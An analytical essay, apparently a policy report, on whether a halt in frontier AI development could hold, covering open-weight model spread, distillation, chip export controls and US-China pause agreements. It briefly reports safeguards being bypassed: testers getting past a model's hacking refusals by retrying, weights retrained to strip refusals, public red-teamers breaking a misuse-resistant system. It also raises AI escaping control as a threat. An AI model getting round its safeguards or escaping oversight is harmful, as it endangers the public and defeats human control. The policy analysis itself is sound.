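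Anyone with a copy can run the model on private machines, for any purpose, and leave no record with anyone else. They can also train it further, either for a particular job or to remove its restrictions. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights, and someone who has the weights can often easily adjust them back. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of their hacking tasks, AISI's testers hardly needed to do this, because trying again a few times was enough.

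Research is the use of downloadable models that matters most for a halt. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone did valuable work with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the programming that made Anthropic's fortune. A hidden team could run many copies of such a model to write and test experiments. If the copies were about seven months behind OpenAI's own agents, in October 2026 they would have matched the agents OpenAI had in March, which finished 23% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. On the same simple assumptions as before, a team could then do at most 1.3 times as much work as it could without them, a modest gain that increases with each new release.

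Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, because the files are so easy to copy. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tunguz (2026). At four bits each, a common compressed format, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive and can be transferred in about three hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If 10,000 people had the file and a government got 99.9% of them to delete it, ten people would still have it, and any of them could share it with everyone else again.

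### How many months behind?

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot makes the Kimi series, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) makes GLM, Alibaba makes Qwen, and DeepSeek releases models under its own name. American companies release some too, including Thinking Machines' Inkling in July 2026 and Amazon's Ergo on 1 December.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models by taking an open-weight model's score on a broad index of abilities and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when someone releases a better open-weight model, which is one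 reason estimates differ.

Estimates of how far open models lag also depend on the test. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, shows a longer lag in hacking than in general ability. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 tests, finds a longer lag on tests with secret questions. Developers may have trained their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the secret tests are probably the better guide.

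| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 |
| Raschka | General ability, Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 6 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, mid-2026 | 4–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 |
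| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with secret questions | 8–10 |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so open-weight models have been catching up in that area. But nearly all these figures measure the lag behind closed models that the public can buy. The leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and open-weight models must be further behind those.

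Running the largest models takes many high-end chips. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3's compressed weights would fill about 18 of them, two more than the 16 that MIRI's draft treaty would allow without registration. A model with 750 billion weights, the size of the one that Z.ai built GLM-5.4 on, would need only five. Users can run these models on fewer chips if they keep most of the weights in ordinary memory and accept slow answers. Smaller models are also improving. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less.

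A secret team running a downloaded model would need fewer chips than a company serving the public, because it would serve only its own members. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of launching Kimi K3 because it had too few chips.

### Three ways to catch up

Moonshot and its Chinese competitors stay close to the frontier with far fewer chips. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The essay examines how a developer might make up a tenfold disadvantage. It focuses on methods that help the poorer developer more than its richer rivals, since methods that help everyone equally don't narrow the gap.

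Companies short of chips can try to make up for it with better research, and the shortage encourages them to find ways to use less compute. DeepSeek has invented several. But testing ideas also takes compute, and the leading companies use most of theirs for experiments. They also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. In his essay, Anson Ho writes that richer companies probably innovate faster.

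Followers can also learn methods from published papers, hire staff who know them, or work out what a competitor must have done. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But the leaders read their competitors' papers too, and a follower that learns a method still needs perhaps three months for a training run, while the leaders keep advancing.

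Only distillation clearly favours the follower. The follower puts questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. In the strict form of the technique, the student learns the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives one word 70% and another 20%, the student learns both numbers, while the text of an answer contains only the word the teacher produced. Customers of closed models usually get just the text, but anyone with a model's weights can calculate all the probabilities, so an open-weight model is also a better teacher.

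Ho cites an experiment in which DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models. One with 32 billion weights scored 94% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97%, and 62% on a PhD-level science test, compared with R1's 72%. One with 1.5 billion weights scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science. Small models evidently retain narrow skills better than broad knowledge. Distillation also needs little data. It took about 4 billion tokens in R1's case, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

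Ho guesses from patchy evidence that distillation cuts the compute needed to reach broadly similar abilities several-fold, though probably by less than tenfold. Developers who are behind would still have to do their own reinforcement learning to get models that reason well in unfamiliar settings, and leading developers could withhold their best models.

Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, fits this pattern. Epoch AI estimates that training it took less than a tenth of the compute used for GPT-5, and it scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index of general capability. But GPT-5 was almost six months old by then, and OpenAI had already released a better model.

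### Going back and going further

Open weights make it nearly impossible to withdraw the abilities that AI models have today. A government could end most ordinary use by ordering websites to delete the files and data centres to stop running them. It could also make the largest models harder to run by registering clusters of chips, but determined users would still have their copies. MIRI's draft treaty only limits further training and doesn't try to withdraw existing abilities.

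It is much less clear that open weights would help someone pass the frontier during a halt. If the leading companies stopped, others could copy their methods and distil their models until they had nearly caught up. After that, they would have no better model to learn from and would have to do their own research, which is where Ho thinks a shortage of compute hurts most.

Suppose a developer outside the agreement has a tenth of the compute that went into the best model, and distillation cuts the compute it needs to a quarter. To match that model, it still needs methods 2.5 times as efficient. That takes about ten months if efficiency triples each year, or about five if it rises tenfold. With a thousandth of the compute, it needs a 250-fold improvement, which takes about five years at the slower rate and 2.4 at the faster one. Both rates would probably fall during a halt, but the time needed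 would still depend heavily on whether the violator has a large data centre or a few hidden racks.

Downloaded weights also shorten the work, because nobody has to repeat the pretraining. A secret team could start from Kimi K3 and try to improve it through reinforcement learning, where a good new method may need relatively little compute. This is the most worrying route, and a cap on large training runs would not cover it. But producing the next generation of open-weight models in the usual way would be hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates that seven leading open-weight models from 2025 each took between 4 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four to five times the draft treaty's limit, and Kimi K2.5 took slightly more.

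### A test of the chip supply

In November 2026 the United States made it harder for Chinese developers to get compute. American export controls had kept them from buying the best chips, but they could rent the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop "remote computing arrangements" from undermining the controls, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

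According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips for a data centre that gives "significant" compute to companies based in China. The rule also requires licences to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s per data centre. At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would need more than seven months to train another Kimi K2.5.

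Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In that case, Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Cornelißen cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad had been decisive in developing Kimi K3. Z.ai has already missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation. The chip rule could delay the model into 2027.

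These are forecasts from unnamed insiders about a rule that was a week old, and companies under export controls have some reason to exaggerate the harm. Still, they support the view that compute limits how fast followers can advance. They also show that the effect may be modest. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months, and a halt would need to last much longer. Meanwhile, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4 and says the model's new design lets it match models three or four times its size. The rule also doesn't affect the weights that people already have.

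Knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons can spread widely without the weapons themselves spreading. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to secrets to design a bomb from published sources. They produced a credible design but had no fissile material. Methods for training AI have also spread widely, while large clusters of chips, like fissile material, have so far remained scarce. But model weights have no nuclear equivalent, because they are a finished product that anyone can copy.

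### The quarrel of July 2026

Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, and its performance alarmed Silicon Valley. Within days, news reports said that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models. In reply, 77 organisations published an open letter on 24 July (PPC Land, *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*). Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

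Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) admits that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. The signatories still oppose a ban. They argue that universities and small companies can build on a strong model without paying for a training run, that outside researchers can examine it for flaws, and that competition keeps prices down. They add that a customer who runs its own copy doesn't depend on a supplier that might raise prices or discontinue the model. They also argue that a few closed models would be "single points of failure", and that defenders against cyberattacks need tools as good as the attackers'.

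Three days later Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would shield companies like his from competition without stopping terrorists or hostile governments, which don't obey American business law. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would have to be worldwide, which would require China's agreement.

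Companies on both sides of the dispute have commercial interests at stake. Nvidia, whose chief executive helped lead the campaign, sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. But these interests don't fully explain the positions people took. OpenAI and Google also depend on closed models, yet they signed, and Amodei opposed the ban that would have protected him most directly.

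The main disagreement is over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive thinks such systems could fend off millions of other attacks. Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, replies that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Amodei suspects that defenders are at a greater disadvantage in biology, where an attacker with a capable enough model might quickly make a pandemic virus, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years.

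Some evidence from computer security supports the pessimists. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Defenders can respond by shipping updates faster, but attackers can still target any who don't.

The letter and the employees' call to pace frontier development appeared four days apart, and people at some companies supported both. One can defend existing models and still want to slow the development of new ones. But an agreement on pace would achieve little if it exempted developers of open-weight models, because everyone else could download those models.

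### Preparing instead of restricting

Some researchers conclude that society should put less effort into keeping AI from spreading and more into withstanding the harm it may do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* made an early academic case for this in 2024. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to stay widely available. They favour several kinds of defence, but call resilience the most neglected and want to make it central.

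Kapoor and Narayanan give the fuller argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They write that nuclear non-proliferation was costly but enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. They see no equivalent in AI, where rivals can match the most advanced models within months. Restrictions would therefore cause only a short delay, and governments trying to enforce them would have to move from export controls to licences for models and limits on what researchers may publish. If a cheaper training method then made the restrictions ineffective, society would be unprepared and suffer more as a result.

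They would rather spend the money on defences that work whatever model an attacker uses. Hospitals, schools and power companies could use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems. Companies that make DNA to order could screen orders more carefully, and governments could track dangerous materials. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools for finding software flaws outperformed people years ago and were free to everyone, and defenders made good use of them. They concede that the early internet went through a painful period before its defences improved.

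Supporters of a halt can fairly reply that followers lag by only months partly because the leaders keep releasing models for them to distil. The lag is therefore weak evidence of how fast followers would advance alone with a restricted supply of chips. Moonshot's forecast suggests that chips are a bottleneck, though their supply is harder to control than uranium's.

They also doubt that resilience can handle the danger that worries them most. Screening DNA orders may stop a terrorist who gets help from a chatbot, but it would do much less against an AI system that escaped control and was better than its opponents at planning, persuasion and hacking. People can prepare for attacks they understand, but a system more capable than any before it might do things nobody had prepared for. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that this is speculation, and that governments should demand stronger evidence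 before restricting people who have harmed no one.

Halting research and strengthening defenses could help each other. AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, but they currently get only a few months before the next advance arrives. If the most capable models stopped improving, hospitals and software companies could catch up with a fixed set of threats. Kapoor and colleagues themselves accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. A halt couldn't replace defensive work, because attackers will still have the models already released.

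Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little to build resilience so far. Building it requires laws, money and cooperation among thousands of organisations, and they describe the US federal government as poor at this kind of work. A halt would need cooperation from far fewer organisations, mainly chipmakers, large developers and the governments that regulate them, but each has much more to lose.

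## Could rival governments agree to stop together?

The governments of the United States and China matter most because nearly all the leading developers are in those two countries. Either government could order its own companies to stop, but neither has. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. As of June 2026, he saw little sign of an arms control agreement to end the race between the superpowers.

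### What a government would give up

American officials fear losing their lead. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the usual argument that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party because AI may soon let governments repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale and change the balance of power among nations. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) puts the lead at only around seven months, so a president who ordered a halt of several years might well hand it to China.

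A halt would also cost the government money. Federal revenue from capital gains taxes fell by about 60% between 2000 and 2002, after the dot-com crash, and a large part of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI. Companies would have less reason to build data centres, and the wider economy would lose any growth that better models might have brought. Voters would notice these losses within months, without ever seeing the disaster the halt had prevented.

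If China stopped too, the United States could keep its lead, but it would still lose the money.

### Washington's answer

President Donald Trump played down the appeals of September 2026. The day after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

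On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The term "super intelligence" is misleading, because the accord covers frontier models in general. Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence".

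It asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Monitoring of what models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment, including whether they hack other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and whether staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives reports from all the others.

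The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal requirements, though it says laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord sets no limit on the rate of progress, so a company could comply fully and still double the speed at which its models improve. Its outside auditors resemble the first step of Amodei's plan, but it lacks the second, in which companies would agree on such limits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

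### Beijing's answer

In his September essay, Amodei asked China to cooperate on pacing and Washington to keep restricting China's access to chips. He wrote that the United States should "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" and should crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Chinese officials responded mainly to the part about chips. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance.

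In early December a reporter asked the ministry about a pause. According to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026), spokeswoman Mao Ning answered that governments must find the right level of regulation and "promptly improve measures to prevent it from getting out of control". She called for a global framework based on broad consensus. She did not say whether China would join a pause.

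China's actions follow the same pattern. Its leader, Xi Jinping, has called for a global governance framework, but he also presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI, which is hard to reconcile with a halt. In 2025 his government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment and register many public chatbots before launching them. This gives officials considerable control over what companies release, but it doesn't limit what they develop. Castillo and Chan also mention a recent article in which the head of the Ministry of State Security urged faster work on a system for managing AI security risks.

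None of this is an offer to stop or a refusal. China has a particular reason to be cautious, because a joint halt would leave it several months behind and Amodei wants the chip controls to continue. An American government in China's position would probably suspect a trick too.

### From banned weapons to a speed limit

Amodei ranked the agreements that rival governments might reach, from the most feasible to the least. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarises the list:

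- **A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses**, such as making biological weapons or letting users make them. Governments would give up almost nothing they want.
- **Testing before release** for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body. Each country would have to let others influence when its products came out.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** This is the only one of the three that would directly slow research.

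A full pause would be harder still. In December Amodei said that if there were a truly global and verifiable pause that included China, "then yes, we should do it". He thought such a pause was very unlikely, especially a lasting one, but said governments should try. This suggests that in November he was rejecting a pause that China would not join or that nobody could verify.

Amodei defends the speed limit by comparing it to the missile treaties of the Cold War. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. A second treaty, signed the same day, restricted defences against missiles, so that neither country could hope to block the other's retaliation and each could still deter the other. Both were about as safe from attack as before, and they avoided some of the expense of an arms race. Amodei thinks that slowing down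 from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would similarly give up little strategic advantage and might make AI much safer.

The comparison helps explain why rivals might accept a limit without trusting each other. But a country with more than a thousand missiles gained almost nothing by hiding another 20, so it mattered little if inspectors missed a few. A country that secretly broke a speed limit on self-improvement might gain more every month. The 1972 freeze also didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries fitted many of their missiles with several warheads, so their arsenals kept growing. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if it limited the wrong thing.

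*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, an essay published before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, proposes something more like a missile cap, in which the two countries would limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each could build. It argues that even this coarse limit would cause a significant delay, because self-improvement depends on adding a great deal of capacity. Like Sanders's bill to stop construction of new data centres, the limit would be easy to check but would leave the existing ones running.

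Häggström thinks the AI industry should stop rather than slow down. He compares it to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In the autumn he described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50. After Amodei announced the 14-day wait, Häggström corrected the figure to 85. The metaphor is fair if the edge is close and nobody can see it. Amodei thinks researchers learn where the edge is by studying each new model, and that they need time to do so.

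### How long would a joint pause hold?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower to study how long the two could keep their promises if each acted only in its own interest.

The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and by picking up what the leader has already discovered, which Gan calls diffusion. Each month diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. In the simplest version, if the gap is *G*, diffusion closes a share *δ* of it each month and the follower's own research closes a further amount *a*, the follower catches up with a halted leader after

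*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months

Gan takes the six-month lag from forecasters at the AI Futures Project, and also their estimate that catching up would take about 12 months. Both figures can be right only if roughly 80% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. In the formula, *δ* is then about 13% and *δG*/*a* is about 3.9, which gives 12 months. The leader could therefore stop alone for up to a year before the follower overtook it.

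Suppose now that both countries agree to pause. Gan assigns these values to the possible results for each country.

| Result for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other responds too late | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

The payoffs rank in the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma between two companies, so without inspections both countries would race. With inspections, the other country may discover cheating in time and restart its own research, which leaves both with 1.0. If the chance of this is *p*, cheating is worth 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*) on average, which is less than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement once *p* is above about 32%.

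How much inspection this takes depends on how long the cheat needs. If the cheat needs *w* months and inspectors would discover a secret program at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance that they find it in that time is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). To reach 32%, *mw* has to be at least 0.383. At the start of the pause *w* is 12, so *m* has to be about 0.032, and inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret program.

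But inspection costs money. In the example, each country pays 27*m* for it and gains 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing (2.5 minus 1.0), so it will pay for at most 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month. With that much inspection, *w* must be at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months, to deter cheating.

During the pause, both countries keep installing chips to serve customers and do safety research. Gan assumes their compute doubles every six months. The later a country starts to cheat, therefore, the faster it can work, even though the gap between the two countries has not changed.

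| Months into the pause | Months a cheat needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

After month 18.9, the time a cheat needs to catch up falls below 6.9 months, and the inspections needed to deter cheating cost more than the agreement is worth. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement holds through month 31.8, when too little of the planned three-year pause remains for a cheat to catch up before it ends. If they cost twice as much, the agreement works only if catching up takes at least 13.8 months. Catching up takes only 12 months even on the first day, so the countries could never agree.

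These dates depend on assumed values, and Gan says no evidence guides some of the most important ones. If the leader would win 60% of a contested race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from the deal, which then holds only until month 2.9. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement would work at the basic cost of inspection. Cheating looks so tempting partly because the model gives a temporary lead a very high value, even though in the example a leader that waited out the whole three years would still reach the final level of AI first.

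The model also counts only the money spent on inspections. It leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn about a country's weaknesses, which is Coe and Vaynman's explanation for why arms control is rare. Including that risk would shorten the agreement or prevent it. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium at every date, because a country that expects the other to cheat does better by racing too. The model can therefore show when a pause could work, but not that governments would choose one.

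Deterrence at the 32% level would still leave considerable danger, because a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. And if AI is as dangerous as in the scenario Gan borrows, where full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would at first rather wait than restart a deadly race. The follower would know this and cheat. Safety research makes the leader's threat to restart believable from month 6.1, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. People who are most frightened of AI therefore can't assume that their fear makes an agreement easier to enforce.

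The general point about the clock is more convincing than the dates, and it shows how negotiators could slow the clock. If both countries did equal amounts of safety research, checked by inspectors, the agreement in the example would last until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. A two-month delay in restarting research would shorten it to month 10.9. Slower growth in compute would help a great deal, and Gan may assume growth that is too fast. Epoch AI's estimate of a 2.6-fold increase in a year implies a doubling time of nearly nine months. If the countries also stopped adding chips, as the proposal to limit data centres suggests, the time to catch up would hardly shrink.

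Gan also tested a rule that makes researchers use an older model, which is close to the waiting period Amodei wants Congress to require. With no foreign rival, the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 68%. If a foreign follower keeps racing, it raises the worldwide risk from 80% to 87%, because the leader slows down most when models are most powerful and the follower catches up. These percentages are again only illustrative, but they support Amodei's view that a speed limit eventually has to include China, and they are a reason to doubt that an American law should come long before a treaty.

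### Five years in Plan A

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, is far more ambitious. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They keep developing AI under inspection until it reaches the level of the best human experts in 2035, pause for five years, and resume in 2040. They open their data centres to inspectors and make their research transparent.

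Five years is more than three times as long as the agreement lasts in Gan's main example. Planning a longer pause doesn't help by itself. In a version with slower AI progress and a six-year pause, cooperation still breaks down at month 19.1.

However, Gan assumes that a cheating government can use its country's whole research program, which would be very hard under Plan A. The government would have to throw out the inspectors, which would raise the alarm, or rely on hidden chips. If, as Gan also assumes, a country needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast, a hidden project with 1% of the country's chips would do its own research at a tenth of the speed. By the simple formula, it would need about 28 months to catch up instead of 12. Plan A would also give the two governments six years to improve their inspections before the pause began. A five-year pause is therefore more plausible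 under Plan A than Gan's main example suggests, provided that the governments find nearly all the chips. Plan A's weakness is that it begins in 2029, while Amodei expects serious danger within a year.

### Who decides that it is over?

Before signing an agreement, a government will want to know how it can leave. Finke examined how eight international agreements end, including the main nuclear treaties, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris climate agreement. They mostly set out how a country can leave, and none describes conditions under which it would lapse because its purpose had been achieved. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 because it wanted to build them, and Russia and the United States let their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons expire in 2026.

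Most supporters of an AI halt want it to end when AI becomes safe, so it needs an end condition tied to safety. Finke compares several conditions for relaxing a limit and finds that the easiest to check are poor indicators of safety. Everyone can tell when five years have passed, but developers would spend the last year preparing to race. A period without AI accidents would be only weak evidence of safety, because the dangerous models would not exist yet. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also cause an accident on purpose.

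Whether researchers have made AI safe is a more relevant question, but answering it would require a test. Finke gives the example of a system trained to resist misuse. Paid testers spent 3,000 hours on it, and none of them got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

A council of experts could judge the evidence instead, but governments might not accept its verdict. Some worry more about unemployment than about AI escaping control, and some will accept more risk than others. Governments could also let a single international project do all the advanced research. That would reduce the pressure to race, but the project would need extraordinary cooperation and might become more powerful than the countries that set it up.

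Finke recommends a compromise in which the limit would last five years and a new organisation would meanwhile work out the conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse, and severe damage to society. If the governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

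Under this plan the halt ends unless governments agree to continue it, so a country that wanted to resume could refuse an extension. The superintelligence ban that campaigners proposed in 2025 would instead last until scientists and the public supported lifting it. Governments would sign Finke's version more readily, knowing they could leave. Someone who thinks the first superintelligence could kill everyone would want the stricter rule, even if fewer countries accepted it.

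### What diplomats had done by December

During Xi's state visit in late September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. The hotline wouldn't restrain research, but it could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. In an encouraging precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1971 to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons, and eight months later they signed their first limits on missiles. They had been negotiating those limits since 1969, though, and no comparable talks on AI are under way.

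The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. It may lead to better testing, but it leaves companies free to develop models as fast as they like.

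Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His appeal is not binding. In June the Toda Peace Institute had argued for going further, with a UN process on verification and a body that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Such a body could restrain research only if the United States and China gave it authority over their own companies.

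On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The prime minister's office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham also wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. Taken literally, that principle could forbid fully automated AI research, which would make the compact the only one of these initiatives to affect the research directly. But the compact is still a proposal, and token human approval might satisfy the principle. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but its leaders usually meet towards the end of the year,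 later than the date by which Amodei expects serious danger.
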